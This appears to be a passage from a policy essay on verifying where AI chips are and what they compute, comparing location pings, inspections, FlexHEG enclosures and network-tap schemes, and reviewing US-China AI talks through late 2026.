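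The cost of visits grows in proportion to both the number of sites and how often inspectors return. Pings have a fixed cost and a smaller cost that grows with the number of chips, so their cost advantage widens as exports rise. The frequency of checks affects that advantage even more than export growth does. Pinging chips daily costs little more than pinging them monthly, but visiting 720 sites every day would cost about $13 billion a year.

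The result depends heavily on how many alarms need a visit. If owners at a fifth of the sites deleted the software, mishandled an update or blocked the pings, inspectors would have to visit 144 sites at a cost of $7.2 million, more than everything else in the system combined would cost. That would still be cheaper than visiting all 720 sites. If half the sites raised an alarm every quarter, the pings would cut the inspection bill only by half, and inspectors would learn little from them about where to go.

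None of these sums is large per chip. Even quarterly visits would cost about $40 per chip a year, compared with an original price of about $34,000 for an H100. The supply of trained inspectors and permission to enter sites would limit inspections before money did. One likely obstacle to pings is getting chipmakers to maintain the software for years on several generations of chips.

The benefits are harder to price. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), an interview with Feldgoise, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, or about 225,000 a year. If the $6 million system prevented 1% of this, it would keep 2,250 chips out of China at about $2,700 each. At that price, even a modest effect would be worth paying for, but the calculation assumes that smugglers wouldn't move the same number of chips by another route.

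### Cost under a treaty

Treaty inspectors would have fewer sites to visit because the draft treaty would gather small clusters into large, shared facilities. If the same 3.6 million chips sat in 36 buildings of 100,000 chips each, visiting each building once a year at the same price per visit would cost $1.8 million, less than the ping system.

That comparison makes inspections look slightly easier than they are. Noticing that 50 chips are missing takes about 300 checks in a building with 5,000 chips and about 6,000 in a building with 100,000, so 36 large buildings need about 216,000 checks, the same as 720 small ones. Keeping chips in fewer buildings reduces travel and makes cameras at the exits affordable, but it doesn't reduce counting time.

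CSET's case for pings is therefore strongest where chips are scattered among many companies and countries, as in the export market. Under a treaty in which governments agreed to consolidate their chips, inspectors could do the main count at an acceptable cost, and pings would mostly show whether anything had changed between visits.

A treaty would also have to cover the chips in the United States and those that China makes. The world's 20 million H100-equivalents would fill 4,000 sites of 5,000 chips each, and inspecting every site once a year would cost $200 million annually. That is less than the price of 6,000 H100s, so cost alone would not be a persuasive reason for either government to refuse.

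### Who should run the system

CSET suggests first letting each company use the method it prefers, so that the industry could develop and test several. After a trial period, BIS could require the ones that worked best or continue to let companies choose. The Act would allow this, and its one-year deadline leaves little time for anything more elaborate. But during the trial, a careless or dishonest company would choose the weakest method available.

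CSET wants a single body to track every chip and report any that are in the wrong place. This body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. An independent organisation certified by BIS would be responsible for the landmark servers.

The Act allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, and to demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards the chips, but it doesn't require the department to do either. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because governments could use it later to verify a treaty. Storing it would cost almost nothing, since a few million entries fit on a laptop. The work is in collecting the entries and updating them whenever a chip moves. Starting at the sale takes far less work than having investigators reconstruct the sales later, as they did with Megaspeed.

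CSET expects location verification to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but does not present it as a solution to smuggling. It stresses that the mechanisms have "significant shortcomings" that limit their net value and have received too little attention. For example, pings can show BIS which chips have stopped responding, but finding those chips would still depend on inspectors and foreign governments.

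Better hardware could close some of these gaps, such as by making the private key much harder to extract, but it would raise the price. Semiconductor Engineering notes that the right solution depends on how precise the location must be and on the effects on power, performance and price. The June text keeps to cheaper methods, because it would give Commerce no mandate to demand physical changes to a chip. Software checks may be enough to make smuggling less profitable, but two rival states would want protection against each other's engineers and would have to pay for hardware that the Act does not require.

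## Devices added to chips and data centres for rivals who do not trust each other

Location software such as Nvidia's depends on a private key, and a government with a laboratory and enough time might extract it from the chip. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around the protections built into existing chips. Engineers have therefore proposed extra hardware for treaties between rivals. One design would seal each chip in a box with a small processor that both governments trust. Another would monitor the data cables of a guarded building without modifying the chips, though both designs would still need inspectors.

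### A second processor in a sealed box

The first design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned three reports on it, all dated April 2025. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describes an enclosure that holds an AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor" that monitors all data going in and out. This processor could sign statements about many things, including how much calculation went into a model. Reporting a location requires much less, only a well-protected private key and a quick reply.

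The enclosure protects the device's key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes walls containing a fine wire mesh. Sensors measure the mesh's electrical resistance, which changes if somebody cuts through the mesh, and a battery keeps the sensors working while the chip is unplugged. If they detect an intrusion, the device erases its key. It can also destroy the AI chip, for example by discharging stored electricity into it.

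Erasing the key stops an ordinary computer from impersonating the chip, but the owner could still run the chip in secret until an inspector came to find out why it had stopped responding. Petrie and Aarne think erasing the key is enough for checking compliance, so the enclosure would only need to be tamper-evident. They want self-destruction only where the device has to guarantee the chip's future behaviour.

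A box that can destroy a chip resembles the kill switch that Chinese officials feared was in the H20. The design keeps the destruction circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. False alarms could still destroy chips. If one box in 10,000 misfired each year, 2,000 of 20 million boxed chips would be lost annually, worth $68 million at the H100's original price.

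Heat makes the box hard to build. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or coolant has to pass through the wall without giving an attacker a way in. Repairs are difficult too, since technicians can't open the box without setting it off. If 0.45% of chips fail each year, a sealed rack of 72 chips has about a 28% chance of at least one failure in a year, compared with 3.5% for a server of eight. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare chips so that the rack can keep running after a few faults.

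Boxes that hold many chips are quicker to design and install, but an attacker gains more from opening each one. Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but find the cost per device hard to estimate. That cost matters a great deal for location tracking, because a state has to free thousands of chips to gain much. If a team needs one week to open a box undetected, ten teams would need 19 years to free 10,000 chips from single-chip boxes, but 14 weeks to free them from 139 rack-sized boxes.

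### Fitting it to new and old chips

Chipmakers could build the guarantee processor into new chips, where it would be hardest to remove. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones from frontier work. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, that displacement would be complete between about the end of 2028 and early 2033, but a treaty would still have to cover the older chips.

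Adding a device to existing servers would be faster. The device could plug into a spare expansion slot or replace the network card, which connects a server to other machines. Petrie and Aarne prefer replacing the network card because the server's traffic with the wider network already passes through it, and because companies other than the chip's designer can make one. Chipmakers could also use a firmware update to reprogram processors already on the chip, which would be even faster but only as secure as the existing hardware.

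Scher and Thiergart point out that adding a device requires temporary access to every chip. Inspectors would have to find each chip, confirm that it was genuine and watch a technician fit the device. The labour is manageable, because if an eight-chip server took an hour, 20 million chips would take 2.5 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,250 technicians.

The hardware could cost far more than the labour. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate a 1–2% increase in cost in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with high-level political support. At the H100's original price, adding even 1% to the cost of 20 million chips would cost $6.8 billion, while visiting all the world's AI data centres once a year might cost about $200 million. FlexHEG would be hard to justify if it were used only to locate chips, but the same device could also check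 what the chips are doing.

### How it would report a location

A FlexHEG device would answer the same timed challenges as an ordinary chip, but with a key that is harder to steal. It could delay its reply so that the result showed only that it was in the permitted region. The landmark server could also be a sealed FlexHEG device, which would help when one government has to rely on a landmark inside the other's territory. An owner could use the devices to prove that all the chips bought for one data centre were still connected to one another.

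The devices could also stop a chip from working when it was too far from an approved landmark. This would make diversion pointless as long as the enclosure stayed intact, but it would also let whoever controlled the landmarks shut down the chips. Two governments that only wanted to check on each other could leave this feature out.

David Dalrymple, who devised FlexHEG, originally hoped that the chips would enforce agreed rules by themselves, so that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. In the first report, Dalrymple and three co-authors conclude that early versions probably can't work this way. Governments would have to believe that the software, the update process and the enclosure were all nearly flawless, and nobody could justify that belief before the devices were widely used. Early versions would therefore need occasional physical inspections, and the inspectors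 would need the registry of owners and locations that Dalrymple had hoped to avoid.

### Trusting whoever made the device

Each government would distrust a device made by the other for the same reasons it distrusts the other's chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that the governments could review an existing open-source security chip, design a new one together, or combine parts from both sides.

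Reviewing an existing chip would be quickest, but a published design could still contain a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. In a joint project, each side could make the other justify every choice, so a feature with no good technical reason would attract attention. Aarne and Petrie think this matters most for the enclosure, because engineers have better methods for checking a chip's logic than an enclosure's strength.

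If the two sides couldn't work together, each could supply a processor built to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would achieve little, but either government could stop the chip by making its own processor give a different output. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and following the majority, which requires a third supplier that both sides accept. Each side could also supply an enclosure, with one nested inside the other. Or each side could make the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open.

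Even a well-designed device could be altered during manufacturing, so Aarne and Petrie want foreign monitors on site, random assignment of chips to different testing centres, and thorough testing of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If someone added n altered devices to production, the chance of testing at least one would be 1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>.

| Altered devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
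|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

This suits location tracking, because a state would need thousands of altered devices to hide enough chips for a large training run. It protects much less well against model theft, since one altered device might be enough to leak a model. The calculation also holds only if the test detects altered devices. Checking devices against the plans would not reveal a weakness in the agreed design, because every device would have that weakness and still match.

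### Watching the building instead

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, proposes copying the traffic that enters and leaves groups of AI servers and letting each government check the copies on computers it trusts. This would avoid the need for a shared chip. The proposal is also known as the "Glass Perimeter" because the only equipment both sides have to trust is simple optical hardware, much of it glass.

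Suppose the United States is checking a data centre in China. The chips are in groups of perhaps a few hundred, and each group connects to the outside only through cables that both governments have inspected. An optical splitter on each cable, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, sends a copy of the light to an American device called a network tap. The copy includes users' questions, the model's answers, file transfers and staff logins. The tap doesn't receive the traffic between chips within a group, which is much larger in volume and mostly numbers that mean little on their own.

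The tap converts each block of traffic into a hash, a short string calculated from the data. Changing one bit of the data gives a different hash, and recovering the data from the hash is impractical. Only the hashes leave the building. A second splitter gives the Chinese operator a copy of the hashes, which the operator checks against hashes calculated from its own record of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. The tap doesn't send the time, because a device rigged to leak data could hide information in the last digits of the timestamp.

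The operator keeps the original traffic, or a way of reproducing it exactly, inside the data centre. The hashes prevent the operator from changing the record later. American officials pick blocks at random, and the operator feeds them into a separate audit room with no ordinary connection to the outside. The room holds at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each government and one trusted by a third party. Each set reruns the work and checks whether the rules allowed it. If the results all match, a short verdict leaves the room. If they differ, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

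A mismatch might come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya warns that a cheater could pass off violations as malfunctions, while a government that treated every fault as a violation would soon wreck the treaty. The two sides would have to run the system long enough to learn which faults are normal, then agree on how to investigate the rest.

### Why the guards stay

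An operator could send data past a tap by running another cable around it, so Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the site. Cameras, sensors or guards would watch the perimeter, everyone who enters and leaves, the equipment they touch and the tap's wiring. Other sensors would check for radio or sound signals that could carry data past the tap. Inspectors would occasionally take splitters and other optical parts to a laboratory. To make bribery harder, the host could insist that inspection teams include people of different backgrounds who watch one another.

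Cankaya aims to keep hidden signals from the chips below a few kilobits a second, since blocking them completely is much harder. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a model's written answers could still get out at about 20 words a second.

The taps sit on cables in a known building and don't locate chips. Guards and inspections establish that the chips are still there, since a government that has admitted foreign guards has let the other side count the chips and watch the exits. The taps add information about what the chips are doing, which counting can't provide. They could also help inspectors notice a removal, because a group of chips can't do as much work after a tenth of them are taken away.

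An optional part of Cankaya's system comes closer to a location check. A device in the building would fill a server's memory with random data, then request unpredictable pieces of it. A server can read its own memory in about a tenth of a microsecond, but fetching the data from another machine takes one or two microseconds even on a very fast network. A fast response would therefore show that the memory was there, even if somebody had stolen the chip's private key. It might not show that the memory belonged to an AI chip rather than a cheaper machine. Filling a whole group's working memory would interrupt its work for tens of minutes. Cankaya also knows of no demonstration that the method can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

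| | FlexHEG | Network taps |
|---|---|---|
| Where the hardware goes | In a sealed box with the chip | On cables leaving a group of servers |
| How a checker knows where the chip is | Timed replies signed with a protected key | Guards, cameras and inspections |
| What both governments must trust | The processors and the enclosure, unless each side supplies its own | Splitters and other simple optical parts |
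| What inspectors do | Watch production and fitting, then visit occasionally | Guard the site continuously and test the optical parts |
| If the owner moves the chip | The replies arrive late or stop | Guards should see it leave |

### Can rivals share a trusted chip?

Cankaya wants researchers to give very low priority to developing chips that both sides can trust. Nuclear arms-control specialists spent three decades trying to build such electronics, Cankaya writes, and failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip without adding circuits or changing its layout. This sabotage would be almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope, and there is no accepted way to prove that a chip is free of it.

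Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful because a guarantee processor would be much simpler than an AI chip. Its designers could publish the plans, and each government could dismantle a random sample. Aarne and Petrie also don't insist that both sides trust every part, since the version with a processor from each government follows the same principle as Cankaya's audit room. But they accept that whatever compares the two processors' outputs would need an enclosure both sides trust, whereas Cankaya puts the comparison in a guarded room.

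Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), consider it infeasible to verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip, because the techniques that might work would destroy it. They are more optimistic about small devices outside the AI chip, which don't need the most advanced manufacturing. Rivals could therefore make these devices together in an older factory, or test them without taking them apart.

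Cankaya's objection is convincing for AI chips and for any device that must judge complicated computations. It is weaker for a device that only reports location, because such a device just has to store a key and sign short messages. The two governments might not need to share a signing processor. Each could put its own in the box with the AI chip and accept only that processor's replies, while the host used a splitter to check what left the building. They would still have to agree on the box, because anyone who could separate the processor from the AI chip could move the chip and leave the processor behind.

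### What could be ready within a few years

Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules on AI work in data centres, but could do so after about five years of serious work. This estimate assumes conditions that make verification harder, namely that developers could train models across many small sites, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that a treaty would cover even secret military and intelligence uses.

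One proposed scheme would require governments to install new verification hardware in data centres and build a neutral data centre to rerun selected work without revealing it to either side. Both governments would also have to inspect all the equipment and then monitor it continuously, so optimism about the hardware depends on inspectors having access.

Harack and colleagues expect new mechanisms inside AI chips to take several years to spread, whereas engineers might design, build and deploy devices outside the chips in as little as several months. The shorter estimate is consistent with Cankaya's aim of installing taps within weeks or months. But Harack and colleagues also say that many questions remain about the cost, difficulty and time of a large installation. The shorter estimate is best read as the time a concentrated project would need to make something that works, not the time to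 equip thousands of sites.

### Checking the 2024 forecast

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that secure on-chip location mechanisms were at least two years away, a period that has now passed. They expected an add-on FlexHEG device to be quicker, taking one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit.

| Forecast | If work had started at once | What had happened by the second half of 2026 |
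|---|---|---|
| A secure mechanism on the chip in at least two years | November 2026 at the earliest | Nvidia's software was in use, but nobody had shown that it could withstand a state |
| An add-on device developed in one to two years | November 2025 to November 2026 | Engineers were working on pilots and parts |
| The device produced and fitted in another year | November 2026 to November 2027 | Engineers were still testing the underlying methods |

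The first forecast has held up, but it was easy to get right because it set only a minimum. The add-on device is behind even the slower schedule, which called for a finished design in November 2026. This delay doesn't show that the engineering is harder than Scher and Thiergart thought, because they were estimating how long a project would take. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a major project would cost $10 million to $100 million. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but said it would take two to four years even with straightforward integration. A fully funded project that started now would therefore reach that scale at the end of 2028 at the earliest.

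A device that only reported location should need less work. Petrie and Aarne estimate 2 to 10 person-years for a tamper-evident enclosure and 12 to 44 for the guarantee processor, including a study of existing hardware. They estimate at least 28 more for software to record and evaluate what the chips are computing, but a location-only device could omit that software. None of these figures covers manufacturing or installation.

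FlexHEG has produced little hardware. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, which is far from a sealed device that can report its location. Two months later, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still called FlexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules".

Engineers have made more visible progress with devices that monitor the servers. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written by the hardware company Amodo in the second half of 2026, describes a pilot that Amodo is building on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot combines network taps with rerunning some of the AI's work, but the paper gives no results for it. Amodo is also studying tap design, power measurement and ways to prove that a machine's memory has been wiped.

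The testbed that Lucid Computing planned for H100 servers is now operating, according to Amodo. Its results should be more informative than a company's private demonstration, although a cooperative research centre is an easier test than a hostile government's data centre.

Cankaya's full system also has gaps. The tap includes a component that removes hidden signals from data, but nobody has built it in the fixed hardware that Cankaya thinks a treaty would need. Engineers have not settled how to install the taps securely or supply them with power. The cost of the taps depends on how much data normally enters and leaves an AI data centre, which is also unclear.

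Shortages of money and people seem to be delaying the work at least as much as physics problems are. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley, California, initiated by the Future of Life Institute and attended by about 40 people. They broadly agreed on a first system to build, with devices outside the chips and a separate set of computers for checking, but they were still planning the demonstrations. Cankaya calls the field "tiny" and short of talent and funding. Amodo reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. Their request may help with funding.

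The workshop's participants found that China had a small but growing AI safety community but almost nobody working on verification for treaties, a gap that more American money would not fill. A jointly designed FlexHEG needs Chinese engineers who can challenge every design choice, and the audit room needs computers that the Chinese government trusts. If American and British researchers finish a design before presenting it to China, Chinese officials will have the same reasons to suspect it as they had with the H20.

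## What the United States and China have agreed so far

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. According to the United States, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither had agreed to let the other count or track its chips. A treaty limiting AI would need these two governments' consent before anyone else's, so their agreements so far are a fair measure of the political will for one.

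### The Washington summit

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced an AI safety dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. A new Board of Trade would negotiate over less sensitive goods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that this left advanced chips, AI and export controls "outside the room".

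In September, four days before Xi's arrival at the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent described this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

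After the summit, the two governments published nearly identical texts, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to establish a channel for reporting incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese State Council's text calls it "AI". This difference is harmless in a press statement, but a treaty would need one agreed definition of an AI chip in both languages.

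The White House did not define "incident." In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the exchange due that month took place. The Chinese state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions no separate session on AI, and neither does the Reuters account of an interview Bessent gave the next day.

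In that interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He then said, more narrowly, that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that picks its own targets in a small skirmish would violate the first statement but perhaps not the second.

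The Chinese report doesn't mention military AI. By Xiong's account, Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, which could apply to civilian as well as military AI. Xi may have gone further in private, or Bessent may have taken a general remark as a commitment on military AI. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

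### What the other side could check

| Commitment | Who has stated it | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (Lima, 2024) | Presidents Biden and Xi | None |
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits (September 2026) | Both governments | None, though each side can see whether the other attends |
| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Both governments | None; each side reports its own incidents |
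| Exchange of model-testing practices (November 2026) | Bessent, as an expectation | None; each side chooses what to share |
| Humans involved in military AI decisions (November 2026) | Bessent; the Chinese report has only human control in general | None |

The dialogue has no inspectors, but an exchange of views doesn't need them. Compliance with the incident channel is harder to verify. If a government broke its promise by hiding an accident, the other would find out only through spies, journalists or damage to its own computers. Still, a government may want to send a warning if it fears that the other will mistake the accident for an attack.

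Locating chips could not verify the military pledge, because knowing that 500 processors are in a command centre doesn't show whether an officer approved a strike. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military AI needs checks by several parties, whereas current AI commitments rely on self-verification. It proposes monitoring the computing power that participating countries use to develop military AI. It suggests that countries could agree on this more easily than on monitoring all advanced AI, because it would interfere less with business and privacy. Companies would probably prefer this to the broader monitoring, though defence ministries would not.

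### Who would negotiate

Asia Society's analysts accept that mistrust and rivalry are fundamental obstacles, but they think bureaucracy may be the more immediate one. In both countries, the officials who know how to test advanced models are not the ones with the authority to make decisions about them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more testing expertise than any other part of the US government, but it can't stop a company from releasing a model. In China, several ministries have a stake in the subject, but no body has clear authority to evaluate models.

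American and Chinese officials held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but the arrangement didn't survive the change of American president. Asia Society attributes this mainly to generalist diplomats and White House staff having run the talks. Its analysts expect the new talks to take at least one or two years and to produce several narrow measures rather than a single arms-control treaty. They expect the first measures to address risks both sides recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology.

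Chip location is a partial exception on the American side. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already licenses exports and visits buyers, so it has authority and practical experience. But its job includes keeping advanced chips out of China, which makes it an awkward choice to propose a neutral register to Chinese officials.

The trade truce between the two countries is also short. The leaders extended it by two months at the September summit, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), while Harack and colleagues think verification needs five years of preparation. That work would have to continue through many trade disputes.

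### A paper with authors from both countries

Discussion outside government has gone further. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings together researchers from China and the West, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose twelve authors include Chinese and American scholars. The paper argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments. It draws lessons from past cooperation about limits as well as possibilities.

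A goal such as "safe AI" has to become a concrete claim before anyone can check it. Amodo gives the example of a claim that a set of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones. A claim such as "these 8,000 chips are in this building" is easier still to check. "Humans remain in control" would have to be made much more specific before an inspector could check it.

Shih and colleagues describe three approaches to checking claims as complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Going by the names, inspections and audits would count as oversight, a chip's signed reply as a kind of proof, and cameras or network taps as infrastructure. A scheme for locating chips would probably use all three.

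The paper also considers how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust, which matters most for sealed hardware such as FlexHEG. It cautions that the mechanisms may not be usable soon, because some are less mature than others and finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing, and discussion with officials and industry. The paper is evidence that Chinese and American scholars can agree on a list of options, but it doesn't commit either government to any of them.

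### The case as Chinese experts put it

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the two countries should set up AI checks before they trust each other. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), published in August, Dong argues that Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections because neither side trusted the other, and that AI checks should likewise be "continuous, independent and jointly designed".

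Dong objects to who sets the standards. American institutions write most of the tests, American companies build the products being tested, and only some institutions get access to the newest models. Dong thinks access depends more on geopolitical camp than on safety record. In Dong's view, terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy, "giving export controls a respectable name". Dong also accepts the American argument that an open safety pledge offers Washington little reassurance if no outsider can verify it.

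Dong proposes checking models through third-party tests before release, tamper-evident records of what an AI system did, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's inner workings. The proposals don't include a register of chips or foreign inspectors in data centres. A Chinese expert can therefore strongly support verification without accepting checks on hardware. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States and more reason to keep the number secret.

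Other Chinese commentators are hopeful in more general terms. After the May summit, a Fudan University commentary (2026) called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable.

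### American arguments for and against

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued before the September meeting that researchers need time to develop ways of controlling advanced AI, and that the two governments could help give them that time. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, wants officials to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare verification measures. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) favours a smaller step, in which the governments share limited information about new threats and about methods for testing models for dangerous abilities.

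IFP presents its proposal as a way of keeping options open, so people can support it without wanting a treaty now. However, the same list recommends that BIS track sales of American chips. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which appears to summarise that list, also calls for extending the American lead over China to gain time and leverage. An American reader may consider this combination a sensible precaution, but Dong would probably think it mixes safety with industrial policy again.

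The Trump administration's objections are broader. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead, and in Shenzhen he said he opposed global regulation of superintelligence, according to *Trump looks forward to 'historic' trilateral meeting with Xi, Putin* (2026). MIRI's draft treaty would give a Coalition Technical Body power over American data centres, which is a very clear example of what the administration rejects.

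Researchers worry more specifically that cooperation on safety can pass on useful technology. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a test for cyberattack skills, which a developer could also use to train those skills into a model. This is a good reason to be careful about sharing tests, but a much weaker reason to avoid cooperating on locating chips, since a camera at an exit or a timed message doesn't show anyone how to train a model. Designing a tamper-proof enclosure together would teach each side something about secure hardware, but that knowledge would mostly help both sides protect things.

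### Tracking built to keep chips from China

The location tools closest to widespread use, including those the Chip Security Act would require, serve American export controls. A treaty would use the same method, timing a chip's replies, to confirm that the chip was in its declared building in Shanghai. The engineering would hardly change, but Chinese officials would have to accept a system designed to keep chips from China.

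China would have practical reasons, as well as pride, for not wanting to declare its chips. If Epoch AI is right that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's AI compute, an honest register would list hundreds of thousands of chips that are there in violation of American law. Nvidia could match their keys or serial numbers to its sales, and BIS could use the matches to close the smuggling routes, which would cut China's future supply. Leaving those chips out would protect the routes, but it would create the kind of hidden stock that a treaty has to prevent.

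An amnesty might solve this. Washington could promise not to use the register for export enforcement, and Beijing could declare every chip regardless of how it arrived. Members of Congress who have spent two years trying to stop smuggling would find that hard to accept, and Beijing would have to trust American officials not to act on the information.

Washington could also offer chips in exchange for China's consent to tracking. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum run by DigiChina at Stanford University, reports that the United States had already eased controls on Nvidia's H200 by May. But Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they build up their own chip industry. If that is right, access to H200s won't do much to persuade China to accept tracking. Access to Blackwell chips might, but the defence bill would bar their sale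 to China.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that AI chips and export controls remained in dispute at the meeting. As long as negotiators keep chips out of the AI talks, they have no forum for discussing how to locate chips.

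### Could a treaty reuse the technology?

Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a test bed for later agreements. They concentrate on methods that officials could put in place within about a year to determine where chips are, who uses them and for what. Inspectors under a treaty would want much the same information.

Some of this would clearly carry over. Engineers would have measured how often legitimately held chips fail to reply, chipmakers would have learned to maintain the software, and auditors would have practice in telling a real server from a dummy. Both sides could use that knowledge. Avellar and Grunewald consider BIS, exporters and accredited third-party auditors as possible checkers. China would have obvious grounds for rejecting BIS and exporters, but auditors could work under a treaty if both governments accredited them.

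Governments have accepted verification tools with worse origins than on-chip tracking. The United States and the Soviet Union built satellites to spy on each other and later relied on them to check arms treaties. But a bad reputation does more damage to on-chip tracking than it did to satellites, because satellites did not need the consent of the country they observed, whereas a chip in China can respond to an American server only if its owner allows it.

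Confidential computing, which protects data from the operator of the machine processing it, is a more encouraging example. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, companies developed it for commercial reasons, and it is probably good enough to begin verifying claims about AI. The private keys in Nvidia's chips serve the same commercial purpose. A treaty that used those keys, with new landmark servers and software that both governments had reviewed, would borrow less from export enforcement than one that adopted Nvidia's or BIS's system.

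So there are strong reasons to think the technology could be reused, but only weak ones to think the United States and China would consent to it. Koopmanschap and Barten, who examine verification mainly as a technical problem, warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may become obstacles before the technical limits do. They also leave open how each country would confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

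Tracking chips in both countries would probably do more to make the system look neutral than better engineering would. The Chip Security Act doesn't cover chips inside the United States, but American officials could offer to let chips in Virginia respond to servers that China had inspected, much as the nuclear powers opened civilian plants to the IAEA. They made no such offer in the statements from September or November, and the White House's hostility to global governance suggests that they would find this arrangement as hard to accept as Beijing would.

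Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could take a first step on chips by exchanging lists of their largest data centres, as Scher and colleagues suggest. This would require no inspectors or new software, and each government could compare the other's list with its own satellite pictures. It would be the first of these commitments that either side could check.
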